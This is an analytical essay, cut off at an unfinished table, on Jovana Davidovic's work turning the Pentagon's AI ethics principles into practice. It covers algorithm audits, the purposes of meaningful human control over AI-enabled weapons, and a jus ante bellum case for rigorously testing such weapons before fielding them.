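# Jovana Davidovic on turning ethical principles for military AI into practice

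## The Pentagon's AI principles and Davidovic's first work on applying ethics, 2020–2022

Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa who works on the ethics of war and of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her recent writing concerns AI-enabled weapons, which use machine learning somewhere in the targeting process, even if only to advise a human. She asks how the people who design, test, buy and use these weapons can act on the general ethical principles that governments have announced for them.

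The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) adopted five such principles in February 2020. One is that its AI should be "reliable". An engineer still has to decide how many tests to run and in what conditions. A procurement officer has to decide what to write into the contract, and a commander has to decide whether a system that worked in the desert will work in a city. They can't get these answers from the word "reliable" or from the department's one-sentence definition of it.

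### The five principles

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. The board consulted AI specialists, ethicists, lawyers and officials, held public listening sessions and ran two practical exercises with defense personnel. It set out its reasoning in *AI Principles* (October 2019). Comparing that document with the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) shows that the department reworded the principles before adopting them. The adopted principles cover both combat and noncombat uses.

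| Principle | What the department adopted | How the board's wording differed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | People were to be responsible for outcomes as well |
| Equitable | The department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | The aim was to avoid such bias, specifically where it would inadvertently harm people |
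| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Only "technical experts" needed that understanding |
| Reliable | Each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it exists | "Robustness" stood in place of "effectiveness" |
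| Governable | Systems do what their designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if they misbehave | Shutdown could be "human or automated", and escalation was a named danger |

The department narrowed what its personnel answer for by dropping "outcomes". It also replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", so the people who must understand a system can now include the officer who uses it.

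The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that its own principles would be hard to meet, most clearly in the case of reliability. That principle covers an AI system's whole lifecycle, from design and development through testing, procurement, fielding and use to later changes. Each stage requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which includes checking that the system meets its specification and that the specification serves the user's purpose. The board judged the traditional techniques insufficient for some machine learning systems, such as those that keep learning after deployment, partly because it can be very difficult to define the uses for which they should be tested. With predictive decision aids, there may be no known right answer to compare an output against. Where several AI systems feed into one another, the board thought that adequate testing of the whole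 "may in fact be impossible".

The equity principle raised a different difficulty. The board avoided the word "fairness" because the department does not want its fights to be fair. The board also wanted some bias. A targeting system should be best at identifying enemy combatants and should avoid harming civilians. The principle therefore applies only to unintended bias, so someone has to decide beforehand which biases a system should have.

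The board described three layers of responsibility. The first covers everyone with authority over a system's design, purchase, testing and training. The second covers commanders and operators during hostilities, who need enough information about how the system behaves to make an informed choice. The third consists of remedies after the fighting, from military discipline to the legal responsibility of the state. The board observed that people often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, and urged the department to establish it with vendors and program managers from the start.

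The board also conceded that "depending upon context, some principles may override others", but it did not rank them. Its discussion of traceability contains a small example of the trouble this can cause. A review after a mission needs stored data, but a small system at the front may have little weight or power to spare for storage. The designer has to weigh a better record against a lighter machine, and the two principles involved don't specify how to make that trade-off.

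### From principles to procedures

*AI Ethical Principles*, an October 2020 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, said the challenge was now to build AI ethics into the Defense Department's many components and missions. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had begun trying out the principles on prototype projects in March 2020, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. The unit published guidelines in November 2021.

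In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued an order to the whole department in a memorandum that reaffirmed the five principles and added six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out (Department of Defense, 2021). The tenets concern governance, the troops' trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce. The tenet on trust is the most concrete because it calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. Hicks also told a new working council to write a Strategy and Implementation Pathway with actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. She signed the Pathway, which contained 64 lines of effort, in June 2022.

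The Department of Defense tied weapons more firmly to the principles in January 2023, when it reissued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In announcing the change, the department explained that weapons that incorporate AI now had to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials. It still did not forbid autonomous weapons, a point Breaking Defense made in the headline of *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

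In November 2023, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, which provided a working method. A project team goes through six activities in sequence: setting foundations, working out what the principles mean for the project, making improvements, evaluating the system's status, keeping a log, and monitoring the system continuously. The team bases its plans for reducing risks on "statements of concern", short factual statements that each identify a risk. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the toolkit also assigns each question to the person best placed to answer it, offers more than 70 software tools, and lets users trace every element back to one of the five principles.

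This is much closer to something an engineer can use. But the CDAO described the process as voluntary, so at the end of 2023 an AI weapons program had to be consistent with the principles without having to use this method. Users also choose which content applies to them, so a team can leave out the awkward questions.

### Davidovic's background

Davidovic came to these problems from just war theory, a branch of philosophy with two classic parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when resort to war is justified, and *jus in bello* concerns how war may be fought, including the ban on targeting civilians. Her later case for testing weapons, made with Mitt Regan, draws on another part, *jus ante bellum*, which concerns just preparation for war. The University of Iowa's *Jovana Davidovic* lists publications on proportionality and necessity in fighting, on whether the law should treat combatants on both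 sides as equals, and on the displacement of civilians as a harm of war. Around 2021 she was also preparing papers on machine learning in military decisions and on who is responsible for those decisions.

Her other posts put her near the people who have to apply such rules. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), she was a resident fellow at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in 2021–22 and is now a senior research fellow there. She and Greg Reichberg lead a PRIO project on the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons.

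Davidovic is also chief ethics officer of BABL AI, a consultancy that audits AI systems, assesses their risks, and works on governance and ethics training. She therefore has a professional stake in the view that AI needs auditing, as do her best-known co-authors on the subject. In the audit article discussed below, all three authors gave BABL AI as an affiliation and declared no potential conflicts of interest. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but the affiliation is relevant to their statement that third-party assessments are "clearly sorely needed".

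### The algorithm audit

About three years before their audit framework appeared, Davidovic, the philosopher Ali Hasan and the physicist Shea Brown faced the prospect of auditing an algorithm. They recall in BABL AI's *Algorithm Auditing Framework* (2021) that they found plenty of principles and proposals but no conceptual framework they could put into practice without improvising, so they made one.

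In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan define an ethical audit as an assessment of the harm an algorithm does to the rights and interests of the people it affects, and of the features or situations that give rise to that harm. They use "algorithm" broadly to include the mathematical function, how people gather its inputs, and how they use its output. Their example is a tool that scores loan applicants. Biased training data can make the tool harmful, but so can the way a loan officer relies on the score, so two technically identical tools can get very different audit results.

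For that reason the auditor begins by settling the audit's purpose, which may be to check compliance with a law or policy, manage a company's risks, or inform people deciding whether to invest in, vote for or deal with something. The auditor then describes the context: who is deploying the algorithm and what they think it does, whether and how a human intervenes, whether and how often anyone updates it, and how well the training data represents the people the algorithm will be applied to.

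The auditor then lists the stakeholders, meaning anyone the algorithm could affect, and their interests. The algorithm can affect people in the same category very differently, so the list has to identify subgroups, such as students of color among the students whose essays a program grades.

Next comes the algorithm itself, which the auditor assesses on thirteen metrics in five groups:

- bias, both statistical and societal
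- effectiveness: accuracy, stability, and economy in the use of data
- transparency about the algorithm's structure, the reasons for its outputs, the fact of its use, and its collection and use of data
- direct impacts: potential for misuse, and infringement of legal rights
- security of access to the algorithm and to its data

Some of these can be assessed by asking a plain question. For stability, the question is whether the same input gives the same output at two different times. The assessment can be a number, a category such as "bad" or "good", or a written account, which the authors consider the most informative.

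What joins the two lists is a "relevancy matrix". For each interest and each metric, the auditor asks how much a poor performance on the metric would threaten the interest. Brown and colleagues fill in a small one for students whose essays an AI grades:

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

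The "medium" reflects the possibility that the vendor uses student essays to update the algorithm, which could compound an existing bias. Relevance should depend only on the context, regardless of the algorithm's test results. Separate teams can then do the two halves of the work, and others can reuse a matrix for a similar algorithm. Keeping the halves apart also helps to catch double-counting.

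Each pairing gets a metric score and a relevancy score. If the grading company tells students nothing about what happens to their essays, the program scores low on transparency of data use. That metric is highly relevant to privacy, so the auditor records "privacy: low, high". A regulator would look for such pairs among the interests it has the authority to protect. A company managing its risks would want a detailed explanation of every such pair so it could fix the problem. The audit does not combine the pairs into a single grade, so a good score in one place cannot hide a bad one elsewhere.

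The matrix makes it easier to apply a principle like "reliable" than the principle alone does. Accuracy and stability can be tested, and the matrix gives a reason to test them in a given setting by identifying whose interests suffer if they are poor. It does not set a threshold, so somebody still has to decide what counts as "low". The authors write that all such assessments need standardized rubrics and that much of this work remains to be done, and they call the whole framework a "sketch". They also set aside who should carry out audits and how auditing bodies should be organized, which is awkward because the auditor may be a firm paid by the algorithm's vendor.

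The framework fits weapons even less well. Brown and colleagues wrote about algorithms that score job applicants, borrowers and students, and they mention autonomous weapons only in passing, as an example of a use that may in itself violate people's rights. They put that example in the "direct impacts" group, which they admit does "not fit neatly" into their framework, because nobody can assess such impacts without already considering the stakeholders' interests. A deeper problem is that an auditor using this method looks for harm to the people an algorithm affects, and a weapon is designed to harm some of them. Before scoring a weapon, the auditor would need *jus in bello* to determine which harms are wrongful. None of the thirteen metrics measures whether an operator can switch the system off, which is central to the Pentagon's "governable" principle.

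*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published later by the German Marshall Fund, finds "no settled understanding" of what an algorithmic audit is. The word can mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data. Birhane, Steed and colleagues still described the field as "muddled and imprecise" in *AI auditing* (2024), three years after the framework came out. Neither criticism is aimed at Brown and colleagues in particular, but both affect how much a buyer should conclude from the statement that a system has passed an audit.

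### Soldier enhancement

Davidovic's second attempt at applying ethics in 2021 was military from the start. It concerned soldier enhancement, which means using drugs, devices or other interventions to improve a soldier's physical or mental performance. The technologies she was studying included brain–computer interfaces. She wrote the article with Forrest Crowell, who worked for the US Department of the Navy, and it came out of a project that brought together academics and military practitioners.

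In *Operationalizing the Ethics of Soldier Enhancement*, Davidovic and Crowell (2021) wanted to give practitioners a usable framework for difficult decisions about enhancement. They aimed to go beyond naming the values that ought to guide such decisions and "to build a mechanism for implementing those principles". The audit article had the same ambition, but an audit gives an assessment to a regulator, a company or a member of the public. Practitioners would use this framework when making the decision itself, and a practitioner helped to write it.

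For *Soldier Enhancement, Consent, and Long-Term Care*, Davidovic and Crowell later interviewed members of US special operations forces about consent and the long-term care that enhanced soldiers should receive. They argued that the literature had left out the views of these potential subjects of enhancement, and that those views matter to the ethical questions.

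## Deciding what human control is for, 2022–2023

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) discussed the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI-enabled weapons, keeping a human in control of them. Well over half the talks at a recent Naval Academy conference on such weapons had touched on it, and almost everyone seemed to agree that it was a good thing. Davidovic was "not so sure" that it could solve every problem people wanted it to.

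Writers on autonomous weapons describe people as in, on or out of the "loop", a cycle of decisions in which a machine takes part. A human in the loop has to act before the weapon attacks. A human on the loop watches and can step in. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. "Meaningful human control" is a broader demand, which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into international talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. States still have not agreed on a definition. The United States avoids the phrase and uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive on autonomous weapons.

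The dispute continues. On November 18, 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). UN-backed talks in Geneva ended three days later. Countries at the talks agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

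The instruction to "keep a human in the loop" leaves out most of what the people who build and buy weapons need to know. In *The End of the Loop*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects an obstruction. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The phrase also sets no standard for what the human contributes, and DiNapoli observes that an inattentive operator still counts. Davidovic makes the more basic complaint that nobody can work out which human to involve, or when, until someone says what the human is there to achieve.

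### Where human judgment can enter

The US program Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE) aimed to let one operator supervise a group of cooperating drones. Davidovic, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, identifies three points in a search-and-destroy mission where the operator exerts control. The operator first draws a box around the area to search. When the drones find what they classify as an enemy target, the operator decides whether to confirm it. Finally, the operator accepts or rejects the plan of attack. Supporters of human control consider this a model arrangement because a person can catch mistakes and it is clear whom to hold responsible.

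Aegis, a ship defense system that dates from the 1970s, works differently. Its radar can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once, too many for a commander to approve one by one. Instead, the commander chooses "doctrines", settings that determine how Aegis treats each kind of threat, using four levels of autonomy. A commander might require human approval for one type of threat and let the system respond alone to another, depending on where the ship is and what is likely to attack it. Commanders therefore exercise most of their judgment before the shooting starts.

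Davidovic accepts this as a form of human control, and she accepts that people can exercise judgment even earlier, when they develop and test a system. She disputes the belief that involving a person close to the moment of firing will make the weapon safe.

### Three reasons for doubt

Some weapons may work worse with a person in the loop. A ship under attack may have to respond faster than anyone can think. In a mission like CODE's, hundreds of drones may share information and change their behavior along the way, so the person who has to approve a target can't follow how the group chose it. People most often justify the approval step on grounds of safety, but if a system makes fewer mistakes without that step, safety is a reason to remove it.

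Davidovic reports no tests of this kind, and says only that insisting on human approval in systems like CODE "might at times be misplaced". Her argument about speed is stronger. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but, according to DiNapoli, usually has little time before the gun fires. The argument is weaker where people and machines make different kinds of mistake. A targeting system could beat its operators on average and still attack a man with his hands up when any of them would have spared him. Testers who looked only at the average would conclude that the operators added nothing.

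Davidovic thinks human control may be an illusion even when the operator has plenty of time and can understand the machine's reasons, because of how developers test these systems. They test the machine and its operators together, as she thinks they should, and when the combination performs badly they change something, often the display.

Davidovic imagines software that gives officers an estimate of how likely an object is to be a legitimate target, and that identifies targets better than people do. In testing, the officers repeatedly distrust it in certain situations, for instance when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't, or when lights flash in the right-hand corner of the screen. The developers remove this misleading information from the display. The officers then rely on the software much more consistently, and they are right to. Officially, they can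 still refuse to act on its estimate, but the developers' changes have made them unlikely to do so.

In this example the change prevents mistakes, so it succeeds as a safety measure, but the operator is no longer much of an independent check. If the object beside the target one day really is a school bus, the operator may have lost the cue that would have caused hesitation. Developers could respond in other ways, such as telling operators when the software tends to fail. Davidovic has therefore shown that testing can leave operators with little real control, though not that it must, so a confirmation button is poor evidence of control.

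Operators can lose control in this way even if nobody adjusts the display to win their agreement. In *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, a reposted blog article, Davidovic (2025) describes a pilot whose algorithms count the people on the ground, identify which are civilians, estimate the chance of killing a civilian, and perhaps recommend what to do. At each step, the algorithms narrow the options the pilot sees.

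The remaining argument in the 2022 essay concerns the weapon that supporters of human control fear most, one that picks its own targets. Operators of the Israeli HARPY, for example, program it before launch to circle over an area, and it destroys the radars it finds there. The HARPY doesn't target people, but Davidovic asks what would be wrong with a similar weapon that did.

Davidovic compares two cases. In one, an operator targets a particular person who is in known enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. In the other, an autonomous system defends the base by looking for anyone who meets the same conditions. She is "not persuaded" that there is a significant moral difference between the cases if the data are equally good. In her view, any difference comes from which method works better, and the operator's distance from the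 final decision doesn't matter in itself.

A lot depends on "equally good". Someone who targets one man has current evidence about him, while someone who defines a class of targets has to trust that the description will still pick out the right people an hour later, when the man with the launcher may be trying to surrender. The definition can include exceptions, but only for situations somebody anticipated. Davidovic could accept all of this, since it is a point about what works. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, also argues that militaries can permissibly use some weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time.

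Davidovic worries that "pretend human control" would distract people from better safeguards. One of those safeguards is not using AI at all in some cases, such as killer robots that use facial recognition. She does not conclude that militaries may use any autonomous weapon that performs well.

### Five purposes

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, which covers courts, medicine and cars as well as weapons, Davidovic (2023) develops these doubts into a method. She complains that writers on human control usually discuss who should exercise it and when, but not why. She identifies five common purposes of human control and argues that each requires a different arrangement.

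The table shows where each purpose of human control places the human and what that person needs to know. Entries marked "inferred" supply answers that Davidovic doesn't give.

| Purpose | Where the human belongs in the lifecycle | What explanation is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever evidence shows that a human reduces mistakes, generally when the system is deployed | The common ways the system fails, and so when not to trust it |
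| Responsibility and accountability | At any of several stages, from development to purchase to use, provided the assignment is clear | Enough for the responsible person to form a justified belief; for accountability, why the system chose A rather than B |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts of dignity, at the last step before the killing | Enough about this target to make a real decision (inferred) |
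| Democratic engagement and consent | At least partly among the people whom the system affects | Enough to consent, object or challenge a result |
| Institutional stability | Where the public can see the human (inferred) | Possibly none, if only the appearance of control matters (inferred) |

Davidovic puts responsibility and accountability in the same row but distinguishes between them. Accountability sometimes requires only a record of why a decision was made, which software that explains an algorithm's output might supply. Responsibility requires a person, because nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible. Legal and moral responsibility may call for different arrangements, as may blaming someone and deciding that it is permissible to harm them in self-defense.

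Applied to CODE, the scheme gives a program office instructions it could follow. If the purpose of control is safety, testers should run missions with and without each of the three approvals and keep the ones that reduce mistakes. If the purpose is responsibility, it may be enough for one officer to draw the box, as long as everyone knows beforehand that this officer answers for what happens inside it. If the purpose is dignity, someone probably has to approve each attack on a person, even if tests show that the approval doesn't improve accuracy. The safety and dignity instructions can therefore conflict. Davidovic recognizes that one call for control may have several purposes, but she doesn't say which should take priority.

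The last two purposes fit weapons less well. An army doesn't ask for the enemy's consent, although the citizens in whose name it fights might claim a say. Institutional stability is hard to reconcile with her essay of the previous year, in which she called the illusion of oversight dangerous. Here she allows that an institution may want only the appearance of control, to win public trust, and she leaves open whether that is a good reason. For a weapon it seems a bad one, because a public that trusts a powerless operator has less reason to demand safeguards that work.

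Others before Davidovic had asked what human control is for. A report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) and the ICRC has one figure titled "Why exercise control?" and another on how to exercise it. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, quoted by DiNapoli, list nine roles for humans in the loop, including correcting errors, protecting dignity and preserving human jobs. Davidovic's more distinctive contribution is to connect each purpose with a stage of the lifecycle and a kind of explanation. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), she called for a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control.

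### The case for meaningful human control

DiNapoli shares much of this dissatisfaction with the loop, but he wants the Defense Department to adopt meaningful human control as its explicit standard for AI in targeting. He defines control of a system as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exert it when they design and test the system, when they operate it, and when they supervise it. Less control at one stage requires more at another. He doesn't require that people be able to intervene in every attack. He also rejects the claim that control is impossible because machines process more data than people can, since a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument.

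DiNapoli cites Davidovic's essay as an example of scholars equating meaningful human control with a human in the loop. She does equate them in a sentence about testing, but her discussion of Aegis shows that she understands control more broadly, so their views are closer than his footnote suggests. The ICRC is stricter than either of them. DiNapoli quotes its doubt about whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects its target.

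His standard would also apply to software that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so a program that only finds and recommends targets can fall outside it. The directive probably wouldn't cover Davidovic's imaginary target-recognition software unless someone built it into a weapon, even though the software shapes what the officers decide.

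One of the better arguments for human control concerns legal responsibility. DiNapoli describes a commander who sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If the description was wrong or too broad, the commander and the intelligence staff are primarily responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell the colors apart and nobody told the commander, perhaps the people who trained its operators are to blame. He concludes that accountability "naturally flows" from control.

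His own account of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*'s 2017 collision with a tanker suggests otherwise. Ten sailors died, and federal investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences. Someone therefore has to assign responsibility beforehand, as Davidovic recommends. She would allow even an arbitrary assignment if it is clear. That may be enough for compensating victims, but it is less promising for war crimes, where guilt usually depends on what a person intended or knew. Her requirement that the responsible person have a justified belief about the system partly addresses this problem.

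The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* treats dignity as a separate issue from control. It argues that a commander can sometimes keep control of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop, but that there may be other reasons to involve a human. People who object on grounds of dignity think that a machine wrongs the person it kills even when it selects the right target, because no human considered whether that person should die.

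DiNapoli similarly argues that people must take part on one side of a war to recognize the humanity of the other side. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they leave a crowded street and then fires, killing some civilians nearby, although one block later no civilians would have been nearby. He considers the strike lawful and asks whether a human would have held off. But the law requires feasible precautions, so if waiting another block had no drawback, the strike may not have been lawful. Its victims are also bystanders, and a programmer could tell the drone to wait, so the example is mostly about safety and supports his view less than it seems to.

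Davidovic's comparison between choosing one target and defining a class answers the safety objection if the data are equally good, but it leaves the dignity objection unanswered. She says that any moral difference comes from what works better, which a defender of dignity denies. Her comparison does weaken the defender's position somewhat, because artillery crews have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. The defender can reply that a shell lands where the crew aims it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects among the people it finds.

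Her school bus example is more damaging to that position. If dignity requires a person to decide, an operator whom developers have steered toward agreement doesn't meet that requirement either. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed a much stricter test, under which the commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and have enough time to deliberate about the target. An operator who confirms one target after another for hundreds of fast-moving drones would struggle to pass it.

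## Just preparation for war and the duty to test AI weapons, 2023

When human control is meant to provide safety, Davidovic would involve a human only if evidence shows that doing so reduces mistakes. That evidence has to come from testing. In 2023, she and Mitt Regan of Georgetown University's law school argued that justice requires a state to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before fielding them.

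Regan and Davidovic made the case briefly in a 2023 journal article, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, with Davidovic leading on testing and Regan on relations with rival states. In a longer report that year, *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan gave more detail on how to test.

### The argument

In 2010 the philosopher Harry van der Linden asked how a state should prepare for possible conflicts so that it starts, fights and ends its wars only justly. *Jus ante bellum* is the attempt to answer him. Regan and Davidovic apply it to AI-enabled weapons in an argument with six steps:

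1. A state must prepare for war in ways that minimize the risk that it will resort to war unjustly or fight unjustly.
2. AI-enabled weapons tend to be brittle, meaning that they work badly outside the circumstances their developers prepared them for. They also tend to be opaque, meaning that operators can't follow the reasons for an output. These features raise both risks.
3. Rigorous testing and legal review lower the risks.
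4. So a state must carry out both before it fields such a weapon.
5. A state that feels threatened by a rival's weapons may rush its own into service untested.
6. So a state must also develop its weapons in ways that make this reaction less likely.

Brittleness is most likely to start a war in a crisis. If a weapon misreads an unusual movement and fires, the other side can't tell whether the attack was deliberate and may retaliate to be safe. Systems that react to one another faster than people can follow might produce a "flash war", like the flash crashes in financial markets. Once a war has begun, the same speed could turn a small mistake into heavy civilian losses before anyone intervened. Regan and Davidovic support these scenarios with earlier theoretical work and accidents in other complex systems, such as nuclear power plants, but they don't cite a case in which an AI-enabled weapon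 set off a conflict.

Taken literally, a duty to "minimize" the risk of misusing AI weapons would require states not to build them. Regan and Davidovic avoid this conclusion by following the philosopher Cécile Fabre, who holds that a state may keep an army to protect people's fundamental rights from violent attack. They add that other states are investing in AI weapons and that AI might reduce civilian casualties. The duty they propose is therefore to reduce risk as far as defense allows, and they don't say how much risk that leaves. In *Jus Ante Bellum and AI-enabled Weapons* (2025), a later version of the argument, Davidovic and Regan set aside calls to ban or restrict the weapons, so they are addressing states that have already decided to go ahead with them.

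In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, the law professor Lubin (2025) notes that different authors use the term *jus ante bellum* for different things. He also reports a complaint by Roger Wertheimer, who suspects that these authors began with prescriptions they already favored and used the prestige of just war theory to promote them. The complaint has some force against the duty to test, which follows almost as easily from *jus in bello*, since an army that must not target civilians needs to know whether its weapon can recognize them. *Jus ante bellum* contributes more to the duty not to frighten rivals into carelessness, which is hard to derive from rules about fighting. It also applies to engineers and buyers who make their decisions years before a war. Lubin thinks international law does little to constrain them. For instance, an act is a war crime only if it is linked to an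 armed conflict.

### Two kinds of trust

Davidovic and Regan want testing to produce calibrated trust, so that people rely on a weapon only as far as its performance in a given context warrants. They also borrow Heather Roff and David Danks's distinction between predictability-based trust, which people have in a tool when they know how it will behave, and values-based trust, which they have in a colleague when they know what the colleague cares about and expect them to act well even in unforeseen situations. A soldier needs only predictability from a rifle. Roff and Danks think a weapon that adapts to its surroundings also calls for values-based trust, but the more it adapts, the harder it is for soldiers to learn its "values".

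Regan and Davidovic respond by building ethical criteria into the tests, so that commanders can expect a weapon to perform predictably and in accordance with *jus in bello*. That would be valuable, but commanders would still be relying on the weapon's predictability, now for outcomes that matter morally. Testers can count how often a model mistakes a surrendering soldier for a fighting one, but not how often it would make mistakes in situations nobody thought to test, which is where Roff and Danks wanted values-based trust to help.

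In a footnote, Regan and Davidovic list remedies for a system that operators can't understand: retrain the operators, change the display, add software that explains the outputs or, in some cases, abandon the algorithm. A year earlier, Davidovic had worried about changing the display, because it can increase reliance by removing the cues that make operators hesitate. A test of calibrated trust therefore has to include cases in which the system is wrong, to see whether operators still catch the error.

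The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, includes calibrated trust among the things to test. Davidovic and Regan took the term from a 2021 presentation on military testing, so its use in the guidebook isn't evidence of Davidovic's influence.

### Six obstacles and eight changes

Davidovic and Regan identify six obstacles to testing AI-enabled weapons and propose eight changes to TEVV. They list the obstacles and changes separately, so matching them involves some interpretation.

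Testers first have to decide what to test. An army might use one object-recognition algorithm both to steer a tank and to identify enemy weapons, and its output may feed another algorithm that recommends tactics to a commander. Performance also depends on the operator. Davidovic and Regan therefore want algorithms tested in various configurations, including in chains and with operators who have had different training. They cite a proposal from the Pentagon's Joint AI Center for four types of test: the algorithm alone, human and machine together, the integrated system, and real users in real scenarios. The results should also determine how the military trains and certifies operators. If operators misread a system's confidence scores in a test, trainees should have to practice reading those scores before they qualify.

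A second obstacle is that a weapon may work well in one climate or region and badly in another, for reasons nobody anticipated. Testers therefore have to help define the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the system should perform as expected. Lubin illustrates the risk with an invented drone fleet called Emberstrike, which its developers train on past fighting in open countryside. In a city, it flags people repairing rooftop antennas, and it produces so many alerts that commanders approve strikes without evaluating them properly. Lubin exaggerated the flaws on purpose, but the example shows why requiring human approval can't make up for using a system outside its envelope. Davidovic and Regan also want testers to compare the weapon in each environment with a human or a system without AI, because a weapon that works fairly well may still be worse than what it replaces.

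Even within the envelope, testers can try only a fraction of what might happen. Testing is harder because the military often assembles a system from components bought from several private firms and may lack suitable data for testing them all. When the risks are high, Davidovic and Regan prefer data from actual conditions to simulations. They also recommend gradual fielding, in which the military certifies a few functions first and allows more unsupervised work as evidence accumulates, much as hospitals do with medical residents. Some of that evidence can come from shadow testing, in which the system runs in the field and records what it would have done while other software prevents it from acting. However, testers can't learn from this how the enemy would have responded if the system had acted.

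An AI system's opacity makes its failures hard to predict. Testers need explanations of why the system misbehaved and where its limits are, while operators need to know how far to rely on it now. Davidovic and Regan recommend choosing explanation tools for each purpose and having systems record data about their own decisions. Since testers can't remove all risk or measure it exactly, when a system does fail, it should also do so "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation.

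The last obstacle is that some systems keep learning in use, and at some point an updated model is effectively a new weapon. Davidovic and Regan want testing to continue throughout the lifecycle. To limit the burden, they propose "modular" retesting, with clear rules about which changes require repeating certain tests and which require starting from scratch.

The same changes may call for another legal weapons review. Lawyers have traditionally done this review after the technical tests, using the results as evidence. Davidovic and Regan want the review and the tests to proceed together, because developers may have to write legal requirements into the technical specification. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano (2025) still described reviews of AI systems as a significant legal and practical challenge.

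The retesting rules are the weakest part of the proposal. Davidovic and Regan say the rules should be clear but don't provide any, so a program office would still have to decide how much change requires retesting.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose an army is considering a model that analyzes drone video to help operators judge whether a vehicle is military. Testers run it on footage of 1,000 civilian vehicles in each of two terrains and count how many it labels "military".

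| Civilian vehicles mistaken for military (invented) | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 5% | 6% |
| Model alone | 2% | 11% |
| Operators using the model | 3% | 9% |

The model helps operators in the desert, although they sometimes overrule it when it is right. In the forest they trust it too much and do worse than without it. Averaged over both terrains, operators do slightly worse with the model (6%) than without it (5.5%). An army that looked only at the average would therefore reject a system that is useful in the desert.

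The number of vehicles also matters. With 100 vehicles, the desert comparison would be three mistakes against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it is 30 against 50, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. A National Academies committee that studied testing for the US Air Force concluded that end users, as much as developers, help define how much testing is enough. It expected users to judge an AI system against what they had before.

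On these figures the army could field the model in the desert as an adviser. But if only ten of 1,000 vehicles on a desert road are military, operators who use the model and spot all ten will also mislabel about 30 civilian vehicles, so three out of four vehicles they call military will be civilian. The label would justify a closer look, but it would be a very bad reason to fire. A comparison with operators working alone would not reveal this problem, because they would do worse, mislabeling about 50. Davidovic and Regan's comparison with alternatives therefore also needs a minimum standard.

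In the forest, operators should work without the model, which can run in shadow mode to collect data. Suppose the vendor retrains it on those data, and the error rate for operators using it in the forest falls from 9% to 4%. The army must then repeat the desert tests too, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it had already learned. If the desert error rate has risen from 3% to 6%, the army should keep using the old version there. Operators also need testing with the new version, since they are used to the old one's mistakes. The lawyers need to see the new results, but the drone's engine doesn't need retesting. Moving the system to a city would require new data and a new envelope.

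### What the measures do for the Pentagon's principles

Regan and Davidovic don't match their measures to the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so the matches and gaps in this table are inferences.

| Principle | Measures that serve it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
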